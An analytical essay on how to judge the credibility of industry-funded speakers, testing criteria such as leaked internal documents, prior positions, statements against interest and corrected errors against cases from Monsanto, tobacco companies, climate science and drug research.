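In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of the evidence on Roundup, a Monsanto weedkiller whose active ingredient is glyphosate. The named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, did not work for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans, and the review became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate.

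In 2017 lawyers for people who blamed Roundup for their cancers obtained and released Monsanto emails. In one, Monsanto executive William Heydens suggested saving money on a new paper by having company staff write it, so that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

The journal did nothing for eight years. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had brought the matter to him until July 2025, when Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who is also an author of the Exxon study, asked for a retraction. He retracted the article in November 2025, mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being named as authors. He also objected that it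 relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to rule out cancer when other studies existed. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes his concern about the "independence and accountability of the authors".

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replied that the article's acknowledgments thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. Williams's college had looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against ghostwriting. In July 2026 more than 60 toxicologists and other specialists, some of whom worked for chemical companies, demanded that the journal reverse the retraction. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues called it censorship to retract a paper without scientific flaws. They said Williams,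 Kroes and Munro could not get access to the studies they left out, and had disclosed this.

The email is good evidence that the public was misled about who wrote the review, but not that Monsanto thought the conclusion was false. A company that sincerely believes its product is safe may still want a professor to make its case. The closest thing to evidence that Monsanto privately disbelieved the conclusion is a 2003 email in which Donna Farmer, a Monsanto toxicologist, told a colleague that "you cannot say that Roundup is not a carcinogen". Her reason was that the company had tested glyphosate far more thoroughly than the finished product, which contains other chemicals. She thought a flat assurance went beyond the evidence, which is a serious thing to find in a company's files, but she was not saying that Roundup caused cancer.

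A reader who learns about the ghostwriting should count the review as a statement by Monsanto. It is like learning that the independent toxicologist in the food additive example was the company's employee, which makes her assurance worth very little. The reader then has to judge glyphosate on the remaining evidence, which experts dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while most national regulators have concluded that it is unlikely to cause cancer when used as directed.

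The judges in the tobacco appeal treated secrecy in the same way. They accepted that firms often hide their support for favourable research without intending fraud. They thought the cigarette makers' long concealment of their role in the passive smoking debate was consistent with the companies knowing that their statements were false, but they upheld the finding of fraud because there was other evidence of what the companies knew.

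### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009, a few weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone hacked into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails to and from its Climatic Research Unit. Critics of climate science said the emails proved fraud, and quoted passages from them as evidence.

The most famous email came from the unit's director, Phil Jones, who wrote in 1999 that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" in a graph "to hide the decline". The decline was in a set of tree-ring measurements, though many people thought he meant global temperatures, which had reached a record high in 1998. Scientists use tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but in some northern forests the rings had stopped matching the thermometers after about 1960 and would have wrongly shown cooling. Jones replaced the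 tree-ring figures for those years with thermometer readings. The "trick" referred to an article in the journal Nature in which Michael Mann had combined the two kinds of data. The mismatch was already public, because Jones's colleague Keith Briffa had published an article about it in the same journal in 1998.

In another email Kevin Trenberth, an American climate scientist, wrote that "we can't account for the lack of warming at the moment" and called this a travesty. He meant that instruments could not track where all the heat in the climate system was going, and he had made the same complaint in a paper published that year. Jones also wrote in 2004 that he and Trenberth would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is", but the report cited both.

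A British parliamentary committee, two panels set up by the university, Mann's own university and several American government bodies investigated the affair. None found that the scientists had fabricated or falsified data. The longest British inquiry, under the retired civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. Sceptics fairly complained that the university had chosen its own investigators. But to test whether Jones's unit could have rigged its temperature record, Russell's team downloaded the raw data from public sources and produced its own record in two days, with similar results.

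The inquiries did find fault with the scientists. Russell's team thought the 1999 graph was misleading because Jones had not explained to readers what he had done with the tree rings. They also found a consistent failure to be open with critics who asked for data. Jones had asked Mann to delete emails about an IPCC report, and the British information regulator said the university had not handled Freedom of Information requests as it should have, though it was too late to prosecute. The emails are good evidence of these faults, but they are not evidence that the scientists doubted global warming.

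If anything, the emails are evidence against the charge of deceit. The hackers presumably wanted to embarrass the scientists and had 13 years of private correspondence to choose from. If the scientists had known that warming wasn't real, at least one of them would probably have said so in an email.

### Missing records and misleading ones

Internal documents showing that the accused knew their claim was false make a very strong case, but they tend to come out late. The 1963 memo about selling nicotine became public in 1994, after a paralegal copied papers from a law firm working for Brown & Williamson. Exxon's first warnings came out after 38 years and Monsanto's ghostwriting after 17. Companies can also destroy the evidence. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven Philip Morris executives had broken her order to preserve documents, and she fined the company $2.75 million, according to the U.S.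 Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

A lack of damaging records about a speaker means little unless someone has looked hard for them. Suppose a listener thinks a company is as likely to be lying as honest, and that a lying company has a 5% chance of being exposed by a leak within ten years. If ten years pass without a leak, the listener's belief that the company is lying should fall only from 50% to about 49%. Now suppose a court makes the company hand over its files, and that such a search would expose a lying company 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the listener's belief should fall from 50% to about 23%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a company deserves more credit if a lawsuit like Kessler's has found nothing damaging than if nobody has sued it.

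Access to private records is also uneven. Lawsuits mostly expose the records of companies with injured customers and the money to compensate them, though they have begun to expose those of some AI companies. Public-records requests can reveal the emails of scientists at state universities, as they did with the plant scientist Kevin Folta's emails about Monsanto, but usually not those of scientists at private universities. One side in a dispute can therefore look more honest than the other because its correspondence is harder to obtain.

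When records do come out, selective quotation can falsely suggest guilt, as it did in the 2009 climate case. Anyone who writes thousands of candid emails will eventually write a sentence that looks terrible in a headline. Reading the whole exchange helps show whether the author was admitting that the public claim was false or only being rude, secretive or careless about something else. In the climate case, it also helped to check whether the supposedly hidden fact had already been published. A trial is better than a leak in this respect, because the accused can put the rest of the file in evidence and call witnesses to explain it.

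The test works better on organisations than on individuals. A company that wants to mislead the public has to tell its staff what to say, commission research and get legal advice, all of which leaves documents. A columnist or professor who doesn't believe what they write doesn't have to tell anyone.

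## Did the speaker hold the view before the money came?

People who face a funding accusation often reply that they said the same thing before anyone paid them. The prior-position test checks this reply against dated statements. Because it doesn't need secret files, it can be used on individual professors or columnists, whom the documents test usually can't be applied to. Courts have long had to decide how much weight to give such a reply.

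### The courts' rule

When a lawyer suggests that a witness has a motive to lie, the other side may want to show that the witness told the same story earlier. Courts once accepted any earlier statement that matched the testimony. According to *Clinging to History* (Jones, 1995), judges began to insist after an English robbery case of 1783 that the witness must have made the statement before the supposed motive arose, because otherwise the witness would have had the same reason to lie then. An American appeal court also pointed out in 1962 that a person could make up a story, tell it to a dozen neighbours and then call them all to court to support it.

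In *Tome v. United States* (1995), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices kept this rule. Prosecutors had accused Tome of sexually abusing his daughter when she was four. He had primary custody of her, and the accusation came out while she was spending the summer with her mother. The defence said the story was invented to keep her from going back to her father. The prosecution then called six witnesses, who repeated what she had told them while she was living with her mother. The jury convicted Tome. An appeal court upheld the conviction, reasoning that people with a motive to lie do not always lie.

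The Supreme Court reversed that decision because the girl had made all these statements after the supposed motive arose. In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a statement from before the motive is a "square rebuttal" of the charge that the motive produced the testimony. He thought a later statement could also help, but only in a "less direct and forceful way". The girl's statements might well have helped show that the abuse happened, but they shed only "minimal light" on whether she had the motive the defence alleged.

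The same is true of paid experts. A scientist who gives the same assurance in fifty interviews after joining a company's payroll has shown only that he is consistent. If he also gave it before he had any connection to the company, the money did not produce it, though he could still be wrong.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought that judges should weigh each statement instead of applying a fixed cut-off date. Someone might lie to help an acquaintance, he wrote, but not if their own child's life depended on the truth, so what they say in that situation is good evidence even if they already had a motive to lie. A spontaneous remark might also be good evidence, as might one made when the motive was still weak. Breyer conceded that most statements made after the cut-off would prove little. Part of the majority's objection was that lawyers preparing a case need to know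 in advance which statements the judge will allow, but this doesn't apply to people listening to a public argument. They can follow Breyer and give a paid speaker some credit for statements made after the money came, if the money does not easily explain them.

### Ronald Fisher and the cigarette makers

Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, doubted that smoking causes lung cancer. He also advised the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee, which British cigarette makers set up in 1956.

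In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a comparison of 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 similar patients without the disease. Men who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day had about 27 times the lung cancer risk of lifelong non-smokers. Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, recalled that most statisticians had seen "a good prima facie case" for further investigation. His first published attack was a letter to the British Medical Journal on 6 July 1957, the earliest of the pieces he later collected in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*. Two days later, a minister answering a question about a report by Fisher described him as "one of the scientific consultants" to the manufacturers' committee, according to Hansard (1957), the official record of the British Parliament. Fisher was therefore almost certainly advising the industry before he criticised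 Doll and Hill in print.

Fisher's private doubts are harder to date. In *Proof of Causality* (2002), Doll recalled that Fisher at first criticised the study privately, but gave no date. If Fisher was already telling colleagues in, say, 1954 that the study was flawed, the manufacturers may have approached him for that reason. Fisher's own recollection suggests otherwise, because "a good prima facie case" is a fairly favourable verdict.

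He did have older convictions that inclined him to doubt that smoking caused cancer. For much of his career he had taught that researchers should assign treatments at random to rule out other explanations. He pointed out that nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke 30 cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke at all. Without such an experiment, he argued, an inherited trait might make people both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer.

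He also hated propaganda. Berridge, in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, describes him as a libertarian who wanted people to see the data and draw their own conclusions. She adds that he criticised Doll and Hill only after a British Medical Journal article had said people should be discouraged from smoking. Doll also thought the article had provoked Fisher more than the study had. The article called for "all the modern devices of publicity", which reminded Fisher of the recent war.

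These convictions help to explain why Fisher was willing to doubt that smoking caused cancer, but they did not commit him to the conclusion that suited the cigarette makers. His 1958 essay praised John Snow's discovery that dirty water spread cholera. Snow had not run a randomised experiment either, but Fisher accepted his conclusion because Snow had used many types of inquiry. By 1958 there were several types of evidence about smoking too. Fisher made much of an oddity in the 1950 data, in which 62% of the cancer patients who smoked said they inhaled, against 67% of the other smokers. Doll complained that Fisher ignored the fuller results of 1952, in which inhaling went with fewer cancers in the large airways but more in the outer parts of the lung. Fisher held his general principle before the money came, but we have no dated record of him applying it to smoking in a way that suited his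 clients before they hired him. An earlier statement is a much better defence if it is as specific as the one under attack.

Stolley's *When Genius Errs* mentions both the consultancy and Fisher's own smoking as possible influences on him. Fisher may later have changed his mind. According to Walter Bodmer, a former student who visited him shortly before his death in 1962, Fisher had come to accept that smoking was a "co-factor" in lung cancer and intended to say so in public. This is one man's recollection, which Doll passed on decades later, but such a change of mind is hard to explain by tobacco money.

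### Seitz, Singer and Folta

The American physicists Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer disputed scientific findings about smoking or the environment for decades. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that both men were mainly defending free markets against the state. Seitz, president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s, was a firm anti-communist long before 1979, when he began to oversee a $45 million programme of medical research grants for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. He later helped to found a think tank that defended Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence and then disputed climate science. Singer argued against costly controls on acid rain in the early 1980s, while serving on a panel appointed by Reagan's White House. About a decade later he attacked the government's findings on passive smoking in a report funded by the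 Tobacco Institute.

If that is right, the tobacco industry did not buy Seitz's and Singer's politics. But their earlier convictions were about communism and regulation, not about smoking or the climate. Someone who believes that regulation leads to socialism has a reason to doubt any finding that would justify more regulation, whoever is paying. The evidence that they were not bought is therefore also evidence that they had another motive, which might have biased them just as much.

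Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, had publicly defended GM crops for years before Monsanto gave the university $25,000 in August 2014 for his work explaining biotechnology to the public. His view was also the mainstream one among plant scientists. The donation is therefore very unlikely to have given him his opinion. But he said afterwards that he had no financial ties to Monsanto. His emails, which became public in 2015, showed that he had thanked the company and promised "a solid return on the investment". He replied that the money had gone to the university for teaching and outreach, not to him or his research.

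Folta passes the prior-position test, but this doesn't excuse his denial. Listeners who learn that a speaker hid a tie have good reason to trust his other statements about himself less, though they have learned nothing new about GM crops. The date of the tie is also debatable. In 2013, before the donation, he answered questions from the public on a website that the biotechnology industry paid for, and its public relations firm sent him draft answers, some of which he used almost word for word.

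### How money can bias a field without changing anyone's mind

Monsanto's $25,000 may not have changed what Folta thought, but it was meant to help more people hear it. When a funder does this across a whole field, the effect can be large. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) explains how, using the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s thought drugs that steadied the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make the problem worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged a drug by whether patients lived longer. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats. Their method took days or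 weeks, while Lown's took years and cost much more.

Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When the companies convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended but did not get to present their views. With generous funding, the companies' preferred researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were using the quick method as well. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

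Morganroth passes the prior-position test because he was recommending the same method in 1978 as in 1986. Holman and Bruner point out that researchers like him could truthfully have denied that industry work had shaped their opinions, since the companies had come to them because of views they already held. Winkle also took industry money, but when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. His warning is the kind of late statement Breyer would have counted, because Winkle made it despite the money.

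The money may also have affected researchers unconsciously. To show that selection is enough on its own, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot change anyone's beliefs or methods. Twenty simulated researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is better, because patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it. But each researcher measures success slightly differently, and some of their methods make the drug look better than it is. In each round the researchers test whichever option they think is better, share their results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer takes over the method of someone already in the field. Newcomers are more likely to copy researchers who run more trials.

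The company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set amount. Suppose the 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, and 5 of them have flattering methods. Those 5 produce 25% of the evidence. If the company pays for 100 extra trials by each of them, the larger of the two amounts in the model, they produce 44%. A newcomer's chance of learning a flattering method rises by about the same amount. If a newcomer with a flattering method replaces one of the other 15, the company funds the newcomer too, and the 6 now produce half of the evidence. The researchers' beliefs follow the evidence, and none of them has done anything dishonest.

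When Holman and Bruner ran the model many times, even modest funding made the researchers much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it worse. Funding had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then couldn't choose researchers by their methods.

They also tested a public agency that gives grants to anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round. This made things worse. A researcher who runs 60 trials unaided does not qualify, but one who also has industry money for 20 more does, so a method that suits industry brings in public money too. The agency helped only if it ignored industry-funded trials. Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also had government grants. Accused scientists sometimes cite their public grants as proof of independence, but this is weak evidence if industry money helped them build the record that won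 the grants.

This model assumes that the company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real company could. In a model published in 2023 without that assumption, the funder starts out knowing nothing about 100 scientists, then becomes more likely to fund those whose results it liked and less likely to fund the others. Over 400 rounds, its funding still drew the scientists away from the truth, and when their methods varied a lot, it led them to the wrong conclusion. A company can therefore mislead scientists without planning to, by renewing the grants that produced results it liked, which many managers would consider good sense.

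The 2023 model also included a funder that chose scientists at random. When this funder worked alongside the company, the scientists' methods had to vary more before the company could pull them to the wrong answer. This supports awarding some research grants by lottery, though a real lottery would probably include only proposals that had passed a quality check.

Both models show that a field of honest scientists can still be biased, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The simulated scientists accept each other's results without question, while real ones argue about methods and sometimes run the decisive trial, as the cardiologists eventually did. Some of the industry-funded researchers helped to lead that trial.

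Holding a view before the money came is therefore a good answer to the charge that someone was bought, but it does not settle whether money gave that person a wider audience than equally qualified opponents. To find that out, a listener has to ask how many opponents there were, how good their work was and whether anyone paid for it. In the early 1980s, that would have meant reading Lown as well as Morganroth.

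### Motives without a starting date

The test also assumes that we can tell when the motive arose. In Tome's case the majority admitted that this might be hard, but pointed out that most common-law courts had managed it for more than a century. That answer is reasonable if the motive is a contract or a grant, though Folta's case shows that a relationship can begin before the first payment. The hope of money can start even earlier. A young researcher may notice which opinions get grants and come to hold one of them years before receiving anything. She can then truthfully say that she held the view first.

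This test is harder to apply to careers. Someone who has studied one danger since graduate school depends on other people taking it seriously, and may have no opinion on record from before that dependence began. An ideology can go back further. Seitz's anti-communism influenced his judgment for decades, and there are no earlier views of his to compare. Fisher's liking for tobacco raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

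Dario Amodei was discussing the risks of advanced AI in 2013, eight years before he helped found Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, has long dismissed such fears. Dates like these can show that someone's opinion did not come from a particular employer, but everyone who builds AI for a living also has a career and reputation at stake in being right about it. If a motive is as old as the opinion, the dates don't help, and it is more useful to look for times when the speaker said something that went against that motive.

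## Has the speaker said or done something that costs them?

The against-interest test treats speakers as more credible when they say or do something that harms their own interests. American federal courts apply a version of it to hearsay, which is a witness's report of what someone else said out of court. They usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the original statement. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception if that person is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The committee behind the rule assumed, in a note that New Jersey Courts quotes, that people do not say such things "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true". In criminal cases the *Federal Rules of Evidence* also require other circumstances that support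 the statement.

The U.S. Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). A sheriff's deputy had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's car. Harris told a federal agent that he was carrying it for a man named Williamson, but refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The judge let the agent repeat what Harris had said, and Williamson was convicted. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment because the exception covers only those parts of a statement that harm the person making it. Harris gave up his only possible defence by admitting that he knew about the cocaine, but he risked very little by saying it was Williamson's, and could hope for the shorter sentence that minor offenders often get for helping to catch major ones.

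Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth". Harris had done this when he told the agent a story about delivering the drugs to a dumpster, which he later admitted he had made up. He may have been telling the truth about Williamson, since the initials of Williamson's sister were on the luggage, but his confession was not a reason to believe him.

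People outside court tend to forget this limit, and once someone has made a painful admission, they are inclined to trust the rest of what that person says. In the earlier example, an employee of a food additive company was very persuasive when she called her company's additive unsafe. If she had added that a competitor's additive was even worse, listeners should have given that remark no more weight than any other company's opinion of a competitor. Similarly, if a firm says that its product is dangerous and that only firms with its safety record should be allowed to sell it, the first claim might lose it customers, but the second would bring it more.

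### Liggett's confession

In March 1996 Bennett LeBow, who controlled the cigarette maker Liggett, settled with smokers who had brought a class action and with five states that wanted repayment for treating sick smokers. No other big American tobacco company had been willing to settle. A year later he made a broader deal with 22 states. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and said that tobacco companies had knowingly marketed cigarettes to children as young as 14. It agreed to hand over internal documents and to let its employees testify against the other companies. No American cigarette maker had admitted these things before, according to The New York Times (1997).

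LeBow's admission looks about as costly as any statement a cigarette company could make. But his four bigger rivals said he was only making a "desperate attempt" to get one of them to take over his failing business. Henry Waxman, a congressman who had campaigned against the industry for years, gave LeBow credit but thought he had acted out of self-interest. Several state officials compared Liggett to a low-level drug dealer who testifies against major traffickers, which is roughly what Harris was.

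LeBow could not carry on as before. Frontline's *1996*, a page from an American television documentary series, explains that he expected Liggett to go bankrupt if even one of the first five states won in court. The 1997 deal obliged Liggett to pay the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, but it lost $14.6 million in 1996, so on those results it would have paid nothing. In 1996 LeBow was also trying to win control of the much larger RJR Nabisco, and he wrote the first settlement so that a merged company could share its terms. RJR's shareholders turned him down.

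Dahiya and Yermack (1999), in *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy*, used share prices to measure who gained and lost. In the three days around the 1997 announcement, shares in Liggett's parent company, Brooke Group, rose 20% more than the market, adding $16 million to its value, while three larger tobacco companies lost about $12 billion between them. In November 1998 the industry agreed to pay $206 billion to 46 states. Because LeBow had already secured easier terms, the states would not go ahead until he agreed to give some of them up. Philip Morris in effect paid him to do so by giving Brooke $300 million for three brands with 0.18% of the market. That was nearly twice Brooke's entire stock market value in 1995. Liggett also avoided payments of about 40 cents a pack as long as it stayed small.

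LeBow could not have known in 1997 that he would do so well, and he took some real risks. The Justice Department refused to give Liggett immunity in its criminal investigation of the industry, and Liggett cooperated anyway. But the states had demanded the admission as part of a deal that LeBow needed, and he would probably have signed it whatever he believed about smoking. The admission therefore added little to the evidence that smoking causes cancer, which was already overwhelming. The documents were potentially much more useful, because outsiders could judge them without trusting LeBow. The other companies went to court the same day to keep them secret.

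### Richard Muller and the Koch foundation

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was under much less pressure than LeBow when he went against what his supporters expected. He thought climate scientists had not dealt properly with their critics' objections, so he founded the Berkeley Earth project to reanalyse the world's temperature records. By 2011 it had raised $623,087, according to Drumm (2011), a guest writer on a legal blog. The largest contribution, $150,000 (about 24%), came from a foundation set up by the oil billionaire Charles Koch, which had also funded opponents of mainstream climate science. The environmental news site Grist attacked the project for taking this money and letting Muller help run it.

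Republicans in the House of Representatives invited Muller to testify in March 2011. He told them that his early results showed a warming trend "very similar to that previously reported by the other groups". Muller (2012) went further in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, writing that humans were "almost entirely the cause".

Muller's team had checked the critics' main complaints. Earlier groups had used fewer than a fifth of the available weather stations, so his team used nearly all of them. To see whether the growth of cities had distorted the record, they repeated the analysis with rural stations only. They also analysed good and poor stations separately, and automated the adjustments so that nobody could alter the figures by hand. None of this made much difference to the result. To find the cause of the warming, they compared the temperature curve with several possible explanations,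 and carbon dioxide fitted best. Muller conceded that a good fit does not prove causation. Scientific American's *Converted Contrarian Argues Humans "Almost Entirely" to Blame for Climate Change* reported that Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had co-written the project's first four papers, declined to work on this one and called the analysis "way oversimplistic".

If Muller had found that the temperature record was badly wrong, he would have pleased the sceptics who had championed him, and probably his largest donor too. His finding that the record was broadly right is therefore good evidence. The Koch foundation also deserves some credit. Its spokeswoman said that grant recipients "hold full control over their findings", and Berkeley Earth's *Financial Support* lists the grant as unrestricted.

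But Muller's conversion was smaller than the headline suggested. In *Medieval Global Warming* (MIT Technology Review, 2003), he attacked a famous graph of past temperatures, but he also wrote that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would probably prove to be "the greatest pollutant of human history". In *Global Warming Bombshell* (Muller, 2004), he said he was concerned about global warming. In 2011 he told an interviewer for Scientific American's *I Stick to Science* that he was not a climate sceptic in the way people use the term. He does seem to have changed his mind about how much of the warming humans caused, because he still called that question open in November 2011. He also gained attention by presenting himself as a convert. PBS (2012) reported that many people who already accepted the science were annoyed that he got more of it than they had, and dismissed him as publicity-hungry.

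His result therefore went against his funder's apparent interest more clearly than against his own. The limit from the Harris case also applies to him. In the same article, Muller wrote that nobody could attribute Hurricane Katrina to global warming and that much of what people blamed on climate change was exaggerated. He may have been right, but he had said similar things for years and his old allies liked to hear them. Confirming the temperature record gave readers a reason to trust him more about that record, but they had no similar reason to trust him more about hurricanes.

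### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, passed by Congress in June 2009 to put tobacco under the FDA. The law restricts marketing to young people, requires large graphic warnings on packs, bans flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, and lets the FDA order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero. A cigarette maker that asks for such rules appears to be acting against its own interest. But rivals, including R.J. Reynolds, complained that the law would protect Philip Morris, the market leader.

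Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, made a similar complaint from the opposite side, as critics of the tobacco industry. They thought the law had many strengths, but that even a perfect one would help Philip Morris because it would tend to keep the market as it was. This law also let products on sale by 15 February 2007 stay on the market without the FDA's approval, while most new ones needed it, so a new cigarette competing with Marlboro would usually need an approval that Marlboro didn't. Restrictions on marketing also make it harder for a small brand to win customers from a big one. But not every part of the law favoured Philip Morris. The ban on flavours exempted menthol, which was a relief to Lorillard, whose leading brand, Newport, was a menthol cigarette.

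The toy-testing law burdened small firms more than Mattel. A rule like that can even increase a large firm's profit. Suppose a leading firm sells 50 million packs a year, five small rivals sell 5 million each, and all of them make 20 cents a pack. The leader's profit is $10 million and each rival's is $1 million. A new rule then costs every firm $5 million a year in testing and paperwork. Each rival would have to charge a dollar more per pack to cover this, so all five close. If the leader takes over their customers and raises its price by 5 cents, it sells 75 million packs at a profit of 25 cents each and makes $18.75 million. After paying for the tests and paperwork, it has $13.75 million, which is $3.75 million more than before the rule.

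These numbers are invented, and some smokers might quit instead of changing brands. But the leader would break even if it picked up only 10 million of the 25 million packs its rivals used to sell. It could truthfully tell Congress that the rule would cost it $5 million a year, and a listener who heard only that would think it was making a sacrifice.

Philip Morris also had reasons unrelated to its rivals for wanting regulation. A 1998 company paper proposed leaving the government to keep consumers informed about the risks of smoking. Glantz and colleagues, who quote the paper, thought this would help shift liability away from cigarette makers. The company's market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005).

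The company's support was therefore poor evidence that it had reformed, or that the rules would hurt it. The law may still have been good for public health, and many medical and health groups that did not sell cigarettes supported it.

### How to estimate the net cost

These cases suggest four things to ask about any statement or action that seems to cost the speaker something.

1. What would have happened if the speaker had kept quiet? In Williamson's case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues thought that no part of Harris's confession should count, because the police had caught him with the drugs and a denial would hardly have helped him. The answer can also change over time. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, a Tobacco Institute memo described the claim that nicotine is addictive as "the most potent weapon a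 prosecuting attorney can have", and the companies routinely denied it through the 1980s. After huge legal losses in the late 1990s, Philip Morris's leaders thought that admitting it would benefit the company. The same admission would have been much better evidence of candour in 1980 than it was in 2000.

2. What was the net cost? This is the difference between how the speaker would have fared by keeping quiet and how they fared by speaking:

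   net cost = position after keeping quiet − position after speaking

A speaker has made a sacrifice only if their losses exceed their gains. For a company with publicly traded shares, the change in share price gives a rough estimate of the net effect, because investors take account of fines, lost sales and rivals' troubles. The estimate works only if the news surprised investors, so it is little use for a law that Congress debated for years. For an individual, a listener has to weigh lost income and friends against new admirers and a bigger audience.

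3. Has the speaker paid the cost, or only announced it? Anthony Watts, a blogger who thought that badly placed weather stations had exaggerated global warming, helped Muller's team choose stations. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, quotes his promise to accept whatever they found, "even if it proves my premise wrong". When they found that it did, he attacked the project. One of his complaints was that Muller had published results before peer review, but the day after Muller's 2012 article appeared, Watts published findings of his own that nobody had peer-reviewed. In the AI debate, a researcher who resigns before their shares vest has already paid, whereas a company that announces a delay in training its next model has paid only for as much of the delay as has passed.

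4. Did anyone else pay more? Large firms are not the only ones that can gain from a burden on everybody. In 1998 the US Senate considered a tobacco bill with a tax of $1.10 a pack, from which companies with less than 3% of the market would be exempt. Dahiya and Yermack report an estimate that this could have been worth $600 million a year to Brooke. Complaints from rivals do not settle the matter, because they would also complain about a good rule. It is more helpful to ask whether the speaker would still support the rule if it fell hardest on them. Philip Morris could have shown this by asking Congress to make the FDA review Marlboro as strictly as a new brand.

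Listeners can rarely put exact figures on a speaker's gains and losses, but they can often tell which were larger. A speaker who lost a lot, and could have avoided it by keeping quiet, probably believes what they said. They could still be wrong, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Muller seems to have understood this, since he put his data and computer programs online and invited anyone who doubted his conclusions to point out the errors.

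## Were the speaker's factual claims refuted, and did they correct them?

Muller invited people who doubted his results to find his mistakes. The refuted-claims test covers the mistakes critics find and how the speaker responds. To apply it, a listener needs a claim precise enough to check, good evidence that it was wrong, and a record of what the speaker said afterwards.

Motive matters much less here than in the other tests. Listeners should drop a refuted claim whether the speaker was bribed, careless or carried away by a good cause. Motive matters again when they decide how far to trust the speaker's other claims, but how the speaker reacted to being wrong is usually a better guide to that than the name of the funder.

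### "Not proven" after 1964

In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes cancer of the lung and larynx in men, but thought the evidence on the oesophagus and bladder was insufficient. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains that a second report, in 1982, added the oesophagus but still left out the bladder. A cigarette maker who said in 1965 that nobody had proved a link with bladder cancer would therefore have been right by the committee's standard.

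But the companies disputed the settled part, and their answer hardly changed between 1964 and 1998, although the evidence grew enormously. The campaign group Expose Tobacco, in *Decades of Lies Show the Tobacco Industry Can't Be Trusted*, quotes Philip Morris's position in 1964: "We don't accept the idea that there are harmful agents in tobacco." In a 1978 booklet, Philip Morris said that "cigarettes have never been proven unsafe". In 1990 R.J. Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged him to share this with his fifth-grade pupils. In 1998 Philip Morris's chairman, Geoffrey Bible, was asked whether anyone had died from smoking and replied that he didn't know.

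They could keep this up partly because they had left no way to prove them wrong. Clarence Cook Little, who directed the industry's research committee, wrote in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" settled the matter. In a 1960 court case he dismissed animal experiments as relevant only to animals. His committee funded no studies of disease rates among smokers. That left experiments on people, which, as Fisher pointed out, nobody could carry out. A listener could have noticed this in 1960 by asking Little what result would change his mind.

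In October 1999 Philip Morris wrote on its website that there was an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer. This was not a correction, because the company reported what doctors believed without saying that it agreed. When a shareholder described the statement as a public admission that cigarettes cause illness, Philip Morris denied this in a letter sent on its behalf to the US financial regulator.

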